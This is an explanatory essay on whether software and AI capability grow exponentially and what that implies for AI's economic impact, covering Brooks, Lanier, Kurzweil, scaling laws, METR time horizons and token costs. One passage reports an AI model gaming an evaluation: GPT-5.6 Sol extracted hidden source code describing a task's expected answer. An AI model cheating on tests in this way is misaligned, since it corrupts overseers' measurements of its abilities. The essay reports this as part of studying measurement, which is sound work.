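# Does Software Follow Exponential Growth? What It Means for Forecasts of AI's Economic Impact

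## The claim that software does not grow exponentially

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per period, so it doubles in a fixed time. Computing power has grown exponentially for more than half a century, and several measures of artificial intelligence (AI) now do too. Yet income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, at much the same pace before computers as after them. Some economists and programmers conclude from this contrast that chips improve exponentially but the usefulness of software does not. Because AI is software, they argue, nobody should expect it to transform the economy suddenly. Their opponents answer that AI can replace workers and speed up research, which earlier software could not do.

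### Growth curves

A quantity that starts at y₀ and grows exponentially at a rate g per period has, after t periods, the value

y(t) = y₀ × (1 + g)^t

A quantity that grows at a constant annual rate g doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate. At 2% a year it doubles in 35 years, and at 40% in about two.

Linear growth adds the same amount each period. Logistic growth (an S-curve) looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Everyday usage of "exponential" ignores these differences. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* explains the word as "number keeps going up faster", which is true of many curves that are not exponential.

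Every path in the table below starts at 1. The linear path adds 1 per period and the exponential path doubles. The logistic path almost doubles at first but has a ceiling of 100. The last path multiplies by 2, then by 3, then by 4, and so on.

| Period | Linear | Exponential | Logistic | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 13.9 | 120 |
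| 6 | 7 | 64 | 39.3 | 5,040 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 72.1 | 362,880 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 91.2 | 39,916,800 |

After two periods the exponential and logistic values differ by only 3%, so early data rarely show whether a trend is near a ceiling. Axios points out that every exponential curve in the real world flattens eventually, but this doesn't tell us when. In an essay published by the online magazine Edge, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil writes that a long exponential can consist of a series of S-curves. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they moved to transistors, which started a new curve.

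The formula applies to incomes as well as chips. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), plots average US income per person on a ratio scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes and exponential growth appears as a straight line. Since the late nineteenth century, the data have stayed close to a line of 2.0% growth a year. Growth at that rate from 1870 to 2024 multiplies income by about 21. So the economy already grows exponentially, and the dispute is about whether AI will raise the rate, by how much and how soon.

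### What would count as sudden

Economists measure total output by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all final goods and services that an economy produces in a period. If the price of software falls fast enough, software can therefore become far more useful while its contribution to GDP barely changes.

Part of GDP growth comes from more labour (hours worked) and more capital (machines and buildings). The rest is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Suppose that output grows by 3%, hours worked by 1% and the capital stock by 3%, and that workers receive two-thirds of all income. Extra labour then accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of the growth and extra capital for 1 point, which leaves 1.3 points of TFP growth. Chad Syverson, in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, describes productivity growth as in effect the speed limit on the rise in living standards. Economists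 have the highest hopes for general-purpose technologies, which spread across most of the economy, as electricity and computers did.

A loose threshold for "sudden transformation" is double-digit growth, where output rises by at least 10% a year and doubles within about seven years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, uses a stricter term, *explosive growth*, for a year in which gross world product (the GDP of the whole world) exceeds 130% of its highest earlier value. Using the highest earlier value excludes rebounds, since an economy that shrinks by a quarter and then grows by a third has only returned to its earlier size. At 30% a year, output doubles in 2.6 years. The review puts the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth before 2100 at about even.

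A rise in US growth from 2% to 3% would meet neither threshold. It would still cut the time income takes to double from 35 years to 23, so a forecast of "no sudden transformation" is compatible with a large effect within one lifetime.

### Five quantities

People who make the claim often reason directly from chips to national income, but the argument involves at least five separate quantities. Computing inputs are the chips and the amount of calculation (compute) that developers use to train or run an AI system. AI capability is what the trained system can do, such as how long a task it can complete. Finished software is the working programs that developers deliver. Use is how many people and firms run those programs, and for how much of their work. Economic output is GDP.

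Fast growth in one of these does not determine how fast the next one grows. If a program improves by the same fixed amount each time computing power doubles, exponential growth in computing power produces only linear growth in performance. Crooked Timber's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) raised this possibility, using weather forecasting as the model, and suggested that most problems may eventually reach a point where steady improvement requires exponentially more calculation.

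Suppose instead that usefulness rises with the tenth root of computing power. If computing power doubles every two years, usefulness doubles every twenty, or grows by about 3.5% a year. This is much slower, but it is still exponential and faster than the growth of US income. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) describes a similar pattern in medicine. Each doubling of computing power helps researchers find drugs and evaluate treatments, yet health improves more like a savings account than like Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Growth like that of a savings account is also exponential, because interest compounds.

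"Software does not grow exponentially" can mean that the gains are linear or that they compound slowly. The two imply quite different gains over thirty years, and few people who have made the claim specified which they meant.

### From Brooks to Kurzweil

The claim is older than the current AI boom, and its best-known early statement was about the work of producing finished software. In *No Silver Bullet*, first published in 1986, Fred Brooks (1987) asked why software costs did not fall as hardware costs did. He argued that hardware was the anomaly, because its performance for its price had improved by six orders of magnitude in thirty years (about 58% a year), which no other technology had done. He predicted that software would never show "twofold gains every two years".

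Brooks based this on a distinction between accidental and essential difficulties. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as slow machines or languages that require programmers to think about registers and bits. Essential difficulties belong to the program itself. Its parts must fit together exactly, follow the arbitrary rules of human institutions, and change as users find new purposes, and it has no shape that anyone can draw. Earlier breakthroughs had removed accidental difficulties, each of which can be removed only once. High-level languages, for example, let programmers write in terms closer to the problem than to the machine, and by most accounts this raised productivity at least fivefold.

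If a new tool eliminates half the work of building a program, productivity doubles, and no further gain can come from that half. A tenfold gain requires eliminating nine-tenths of the work, and Brooks doubted that unnecessary labour still made up that much of a programmer's job. Economists use the same arithmetic in arguments about AI.

He was equally doubtful about AI as a remedy, because the hard part of software was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". The AI he considered included speech recognition and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), so his doubt does not necessarily apply to systems that write code themselves. His point about deciding what to build is harder to dismiss, since it depends more on the task than on the tool.

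Brooks expected a disciplined effort on many fronts to bring a tenfold improvement in software eventually. He denied that any *single* development would do so within a decade, which would require growth of 26% a year. He gave no date for the eventual improvement, but even spread over thirty years it would mean 8% a year, four times the growth rate of US income. His essay is therefore weak evidence that software production does not grow exponentially, though it is strong evidence that it lags behind hardware.

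Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, criticized the quality of software rather than the cost of making it. *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) answered writers who expected Moore's Law to produce superhuman machines, perhaps by 2020. In it, he described a "reverse Moore's Law", under which programs become slower and more bloated as processors become faster. His new laptop took all night to index his files for searching, although it was far faster in every respect than the laptop that had done this in about an hour ten years earlier.

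Lanier's explanation was partly mathematical. In many programs, doubling the data much more than doubles the work. If the work grows with the square of the number of files, a computer that is twice as fast but holds twice as many files has four times the work and takes twice as long. He added that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks, and that old code accumulates in large programs, which tend to break rather than adapt. He joked that if hardware kept improving while software stayed mediocre, we would live on a "planet of helpdesks" where maintenance occupied almost everyone alive.

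Kurzweil replied in Edge by inviting Lanier to do a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that software responds slowly because users keep asking for more functions, and that faster chips would soon remove the delays if users stopped asking. He also named complex programs that seldom fail, such as those that land aircraft. The two accounts are more compatible than either man allowed, because users and programmers devoted the extra speed to features, which response times don't measure. But neither man measured how much those features were worth, so the exchange leaves the growth rate of software's usefulness unknown.

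The software industry already joked about the problem Lanier complained of. In *Spending Moore's Dividend*, a Microsoft Research report, James Larus (2008) put the rise in processor performance at 40–50% a year over three decades and asked where the gain had gone. His epigraph was "Grove giveth and Gates taketh away", which refers to Andy Grove of Intel and Bill Gates of Microsoft. A writer on the blog Crooked Timber had earlier asked whether the same thing might happen to a whole economy.

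Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves applied the argument to AI capability in "The Singularity Isn't Near," published in MIT's *Technology Review* in October 2011. They disputed Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" around 2045, when machines more intelligent than people would make the future impossible to predict. Allen and Greaves argued that running existing software faster does not make it smarter. They thought smarter software would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition, and they expected that research to meet a "complexity brake": the more researchers learn about the brain, the more complicated the next layer turns out to be. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long passages from the article and from Kurzweil's reply.

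According to *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil wrote his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* partly to answer the charge that hardware advances exponentially while software is "stuck in the mud". His evidence on the progress of algorithms belongs with the measurements of AI itself. His own forecast went beyond exponential growth. In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes, he claimed "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth" and expected the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate.

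He made two main points against Allen and Greaves. First, individual technology projects are unpredictable, but so are individual molecules, and the laws of thermodynamics still predict how a gas behaves. Second, the brain's design cannot be hopelessly complicated, because it has to fit into the genome. The genome holds tens of millions of bytes of design information for some 100 trillion connections, which implies enormous repetition. The comparison with gases is weaker, since physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its particles and nobody has a comparable derivation for technological progress. The genome argument does limit how much there is to discover, but it does not show that discovering it is easy, because a short design can be very hard to work out.

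AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) set out Allen and Greaves's reasoning step by step and found only qualitative support for the crucial premise, that progress in brain science and AI was too slow. Without a measure of how much progress is needed or how fast it is being made, a reader cannot tell whether slow progress would miss a particular date.

Developers have since built today's leading AI systems by training them on very large amounts of data, without first acquiring the theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that the difficulty of the tasks AI models could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. They add that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that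 AI software as such cannot improve exponentially.

### The claim in 2026

Economists who expect modest economic effects from AI now tend to accept that its capability is growing very fast, but they expect the slowdown to come in turning that capability into economic output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by Timothy Taylor, the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, is an example. Drawing on Jones, Taylor notes that average American growth has stayed near 2% since 1870, even as the economy absorbed electric light and factory power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors, and the internet.

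Computers are his most vivid example. A desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, or about 27 doublings. Over half a century, 2% annual growth multiplies income by 2.7. Taylor asks whether anyone in 1970 who knew how the price of computing would change would have predicted unchanged economic growth. Jones attributes the gap to "weak links", tasks that limit total output because other tasks cannot replace them.

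The steady line does not settle whether AI will raise growth. It may mean that even an enormous technology does not change the growth rate. Jones also suggests that electricity and computers may have kept growth from *falling* as older sources of progress ran out. If so, a technology can matter a great deal without raising the growth rate, and AI might only keep growth at 2% for a while longer. The record also covers only one country and a handful of general-purpose technologies, none of which could do most of the mental work that people do for a living. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise growth rates, but expects weak links to delay the acceleration.

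AI executives and economists still disagree widely about AI's economic impact. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) contrasts executives who expect large effects within decades or even years with economists whose papers suggest output about 4% higher by 2040. He attributes most of the gap to the weight economists give to weak links. O'Neill and colleagues attribute it to a disagreement about the technology. AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn almost any intellectual task a human can do, and most economists do not. O'Neill and colleagues also object that the low estimates are based only on the capabilities of recent models such as GPT-4, released in 2023, and not on what later models may do.

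## What improves exponentially: chips, algorithms and AI capability

Chips have the longest record of exponential improvement. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, saw that the density of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that this would continue (*How do you measure an AI boom?*, The Indian Express). The doubling time later settled at two years, or about 41% growth a year. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024), microprocessor efficiency has roughly kept to that pace for more than half a century.

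The compute behind the largest AI training runs has grown much faster. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Korinek gives a doubling time of six months over the past decade, which means fourfold growth each year and sixteenfold growth every two years. Better chips account for only a factor of two in that sixteenfold growth. The other factor of eight came from developers' budgets, which almost tripled each year. Budgets can't grow like that for as long as Moore's law has lasted, because if costs tripled each year, a $1 billion training run would cost $1 trillion after little more than six years.

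### The efficiency of ordinary software

Brooks compared hardware with the work of writing programs, and Lanier compared it with the speed of finished ones. A narrower test of software is whether its methods improve, so that the same problem takes less calculation. Kurzweil's evidence that they do came from Martin Grötschel, a German optimization specialist. The US President's science advisers reported Grötschel's benchmark in *Designing a Digital Future* (2010). It was a production-planning problem in linear programming, a technique for finding the best plan under fixed constraints.

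With the computers and algorithms of 1988, the problem would have taken 82 years to solve. In 2003 it took about a minute, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. Over the fifteen years, these factors equal annual improvements of 58% for hardware and slightly more than 100% for software.

Algorithms improve at such different rates that one problem cannot show what is typical. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson traced the history of 113 algorithm families in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). Each family consists of the known methods for solving one kind of problem. Nearly half had improved little or not at all. For large problems, 43% had improved at least as fast as hardware, and 14% had improved far faster.

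A better algorithm often changes how the number of steps grows with the amount of data, so the speedup depends on the size of the problem. If a new method needs n × log₂ n steps where the old one needed n², it is about 100 times faster with a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster with a million. Some families of algorithms also approach a limit. Sorting by comparing items has been close to its theoretical minimum since the 1940s, so no future method can make it much faster. Algorithms therefore tend to improve in jumps, and the smooth yearly rates above are averages over those jumps.

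Finished programs often still feel slow. In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained that "software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster". He credited the remark to a colleague, but others named it Wirth's law. Wirth recalled text editors that fitted into 8,000 bytes of memory, while those of 1995 needed a hundred times as much. Lanier made much the same complaint five years later with his "reverse Moore's law".

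Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2020 how much speed such habits can waste. A short program in Python, a language that is convenient for programmers but slow to run, took about seven hours to multiply two large matrices. A version they tuned to the same machine took less than half a second. The slowness that Wirth described is real, but it mostly reflects how programmers choose to use cheap computing power, not a limit on how efficient software can be.

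### Algorithmic progress in AI

Researchers usually measure progress in AI algorithms by how much less compute a developer needs each year to get the same result. Korinek uses an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) that this requirement fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year in text prediction. Multiplied by the fourfold annual growth in compute, this gives a tenfold annual rise in *effective compute*, the amount of compute that a developer with unchanged methods would have needed for the same result.

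Later estimates vary widely. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT published two in late 2025, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and *The Price of Progress*. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives another from the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The table converts them all to annual rates.

| Estimate | Result held constant | Gain per year |
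|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Accuracy of text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | Accuracy of text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.2× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Accuracy of text prediction, 2012–2023 | At most 1.5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, from prices | Benchmark score of openly available models | 3× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks completed | 3.5× (range 2× to 37×) |

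Much of the disagreement comes from differences in model size. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations one at a time from small models and, even after including others from the literature, could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Ho's estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period. They closed most of the gap by comparing models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a small advantage over its predecessor in small models and a very large one in large models. So the rate of algorithmic progress depends on how much compute a developer has, and someone training a small model has gained much less from the past decade's ideas than the headline figures suggest.

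The estimates also cover different things. Ho and colleagues measured only text prediction, whereas Whitfill and colleagues included the later stages of training that teach a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Whitfill and colleagues calculated algorithmic progress as a residual, much as economists calculate TFP. They subtracted the part of the growth in task length that extra compute explained and attributed the rest to better methods, though that remainder would also include gains from better data. Their range runs from a doubling to a 37-fold gain each year, so the point estimate deserves little weight on its own.

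Recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data. METR found that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding nineteen months, and that faster growth in compute was not the cause. If effective compute had been growing because compute rose fourfold and methods improved 3.5-fold each year, such an acceleration would require methods to improve almost 40-fold a year.

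That is a very large number to base on one company's index. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the result. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty.

### How compute becomes capability

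A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and developers measure how far its predictions miss. *Scaling laws* describe how this error falls as compute rises:

L(C) = E + (C₀ ÷ C)^α

Here L is the prediction error, C is the compute used for training, C₀ is a constant and E is the error that no model could remove, because a sentence can often continue in several reasonable ways. The exponent α determines how quickly the reducible error shrinks as compute grows. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who published influential scaling laws for language models in 2020, estimated α at about 0.05.

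With that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). A thousand times the compute cuts it by about 29%, and halving it takes about a million times the compute.

These steeply diminishing returns are compatible with exponential progress over time. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, the reducible error falls by 11% each year and halves every six years. A constant percentage decline is exponential, and it looks linear only when one plots the logarithm of the error. Zvi, in *AI #197*, reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction error, so two researchers tracking the same predictions can draw differently shaped curves if one plots perplexity and the other plots error.

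Customers pay for what a model can do, though, and that can change a lot when prediction error falls only slightly. Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used similar training methods but very different amounts of compute. Over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, the length of task a model could complete rose roughly as compute to the power of 0.45. On that estimate, a tenfold increase in compute, which removes 11% of the reducible error, makes the tasks a model can complete 2.8 times as long.

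If effective compute rises tenfold a year, the same relationship predicts that task length should double about every eight months. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven. The agreement is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only two model families, and the curve flattened somewhat among the largest models.

### The same progress on two scales

Two measures of general capability now dominate discussion, and their graphs look quite different. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from dozens of tests. Epoch assumes that each model has a single capability c and that each test has a difficulty d and a steepness a, and then finds the values that best reproduce the scores in this formula:

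share of questions correct = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

The method allows Epoch to compare models that never took the same tests, as long as other models' results connect those tests. The resulting index has no natural zero. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, much as Celsius assigned numbers to freezing and boiling water. It is therefore meaningless to call a model with 150 points "20% more capable" than one with 125.

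METR measures an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. A time horizon does have a natural zero, so a two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon. The next table gives index values from Epoch AI and horizons from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, for three OpenAI models.

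| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points while the time horizon grew 45-fold. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. Epoch AI's analysis of September 2026 estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. By Naam's rule, this linear growth in the index corresponds to 2.8 doublings of the time horizon each year, or one roughly every four months.

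GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167 on Epoch's index. We can describe progress in the year since GPT-5 as a gain of 17 points or as a tenfold increase in the length of manageable tasks, and both descriptions fit the data equally well. Whether AI capability is growing exponentially therefore depends on the unit of measurement, and an economic forecast needs a unit with a known relation to the value of the work.

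### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt most of them, and METR records the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI system then attempts every task six times. METR fits a falling S-curve to the results, which one can write as

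P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon and b determines how steeply success falls with length. The horizon measures difficulty. It is not the time for which a system can work unattended, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people.

The seven-month doubling time comes from the first version of the measure, introduced in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR (2026) revised the task suite in January and re-estimated 14 of the original 33 models. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* puts growth on the new suite at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow again. Developers have recently made large gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for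 success. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of their compute, the compute used for it can no longer grow faster than the total.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data through early 2025 better than a linear curve or a hyperbolic one, which grows faster than exponentially. METR also rejects a logistic curve (an S-curve) for now because it sees no slowdown, although a logistic curve far below its ceiling wouldn't show one either.

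The test is nearly too easy to measure recent models. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, there is little evidence of where it would start to fail. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January suite had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Estimates of 30 to 40 hours for later models, such as Benjamin Todd's, which Naam discusses, are extrapolations from other indexes.

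Cheating complicates the measurements further. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

The tasks leave out much of ordinary work. They are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws on METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real jobs: they involve no other people or agents, little need to manage limited resources and little penalty for mistakes. He also objects that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group.

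METR acknowledges that its contractors probably take longer than someone already familiar with a project, because they lack that person's background knowledge. A two-hour task on its scale is therefore closer to two hours' work for a new employee. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, although it has found similar exponential trends in other fields.

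In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of the accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where success required judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

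### Fifty per cent and eighty per cent

A worker who fails half the time is of limited use unless somebody can easily check the results. Horizons are much shorter at 80% success. On METR's original task suite, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes, roughly a fifth as long. These two figures imply that b in the formula above is about 0.83, so GPT-5 should complete an eight-hour task about one time in four.

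The same curve would put its 99% horizon at around half a minute. METR does not report horizons for success rates that high because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that knows which tasks belong to the first group can get more reliable results from the system than the average suggests.

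METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons double at about the same rate. If so, demanding higher reliability delays each milestone without slowing the trend. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, it lags by about 2.3 doublings, which is about nine months if horizons double every four months and sixteen if they double every seven.

### Which unit tracks economic value?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak tried to convert time horizons into automated work in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory). He supposes that the share of an industry's tasks that take a person longer than T is proportional to 1 ÷ T. Each doubling of the horizon then halves the share of tasks that AI cannot do. If the horizon doubles every six months, an industry goes from half automated to 97% automated in two years, because four halvings cut the share left to automate from 1/2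 to 1/32.

Barak calls the assumption "very rough and not really justified", and the predicted pace of automation depends heavily on it. If long tasks are more common, so that the remaining share falls only with the tenth root of the horizon, each doubling of the horizon would remove about 7% of the remaining tasks, and halving them would take ten doublings. At one doubling every six months, that is five years, compared with six months under Barak's assumption, even though the horizon grows at the same exponential rate in both cases. Predicting the pace of automation from the horizon therefore also requires knowing how long an industry's tasks are and whether their length is what makes them hard.

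Even under Barak's assumption, successive doublings of the horizon add 25% of all tasks, then 12.5%, then about 6%. The share of automated work cannot exceed 100%, so it levels off while the horizon keeps growing exponentially. Barak also ignores the time firms need to adopt a capable system, and he notes that automation has advanced slowly and roughly linearly over the past eighty years.

He expects AI to do worse on messy real work than on tests, and compares the difference to a tax. If this "messiness tax" is a constant fraction, real-world horizons are shorter than METR's but double just as quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check, using data on the company's own research. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's coding agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step programming work, rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person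 two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Fitting METR's type of curve to those four percentages gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. But the 80% horizon would have risen only from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are crude, especially at 80%, where the curve extends far below the shortest tasks in the data. If they are roughly right, the tax was stable for work that tolerates frequent failure but increased for work that does not.

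Naam reached a similar conclusion from OpenAI's fuller data. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI. His estimate for Google is nine minutes. The METR horizons predicted from ECI scores are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. Part of the gap arises because an expert who knows the code may need a tenth of the time that METR's contractors do, but Naam argues that the gap is too large for this alone to explain and is growing.

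Both companies' figures cover AI research, which is not typical of the economy, and success rates varied widely even there. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models. So no current index measures economic value directly. The 80% horizon on real work comes closest, because it accounts for both reliability and messiness, and it has grown the most slowly.

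### If compute growth slows

A trend that depends on tripling budgets may not outlast them. Whitfill and colleagues model the time horizon Y as a function of effective compute, A × C, where A is the quality of the methods and C is training compute. Better methods come from experiments, which also require compute, and become harder to find over time. In the long run, the model then gives a simple result:

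growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of compute

The constant c combines the direct effect of larger training runs with the indirect effect of more experiments. Its estimated value is about 0.9, so time horizons grow almost as fast as compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does that of the time horizon, because training runs grow more slowly and the developer makes fewer discoveries through experiments.

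They applied this to OpenAI's projection, in which compute grows at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI systems would then reach 50% success on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. Milestones with lower success rates are delayed less because they arrive earlier, while compute is still growing fast.

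Changing the assumptions can make the estimated slowdown smaller or larger. When Whitfill and colleagues treated researchers as a separate input that keeps growing, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. When they allowed for the flattening they saw among the largest models, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

Their starting trend already looks slow. A month of work is about 167 hours, less than four doublings above the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling, the 50% milestone would arrive in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The model also assumes that AI researchers cannot keep improving methods without more compute. If METR has interpreted Anthropic's acceleration correctly, capability growth sped up there although compute growth did not. Naam cites an analysis by the economists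 Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, which would be easier to reconcile with the model.

### Cheaper tokens and the price of finished work

Developers charge for AI by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen faster than almost any other price in the economy. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten each year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they estimated that better algorithms accounted for about a threefold gain each year. A 2025 Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score.

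Barak concludes that once AI can do a job, the cost of having it do that job could become insignificant within a year. This holds only if the job stays the same and the quantity of tokens does too. A buyer who wants a finished task pays

cost per completed task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ success rate

Newer systems often write out long chains of reasoning, use tools and check their own work. If the token price falls tenfold while a system uses twenty times as many tokens, each attempt costs twice as much. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run.

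In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a benchmark that shows how expensive difficult work remains for AI systems. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, and allows up to eight hours for each task. The best performer, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks at an average cost of $51.41 per attempt, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 10.9% at $16.29.

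Dividing by the success rates gives about $430 per completed task for the first and $150 for the second, excluding the cost of paying someone to check which attempts worked. Every model failed every legal task, so no cost per completed task can be calculated for legal work. The comparison is flawed because safety filters blocked some models in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. It also includes no earlier results from which to calculate a trend.

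Total spending on AI can rise even when each task becomes cheaper. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September, and the top tenth of researchers by usage each used at least $23,000 worth a day. Researchers evidently found more work worth giving to the agents. But growth in spending measures how much AI people use, and is weak evidence of how much finished work they get for each dollar.

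## From faster coding to software that people use

Generative AI has advanced further in software development than in most other work, and researchers can use public records to trace that work from the first line of code to the user. Programmers save a set of related changes as a *commit*. When a piece of work is ready, they submit its commits as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews and merges into the main version of the program. From time to time, the team packages that version as a *release*, which people can download and perhaps keep using. A gain in coding speed has to pass through all of these steps before users benefit.

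### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that the benefit of speeding up one part of a calculation depends on how much of the total time that part takes. If it takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, then

speedup of the whole = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

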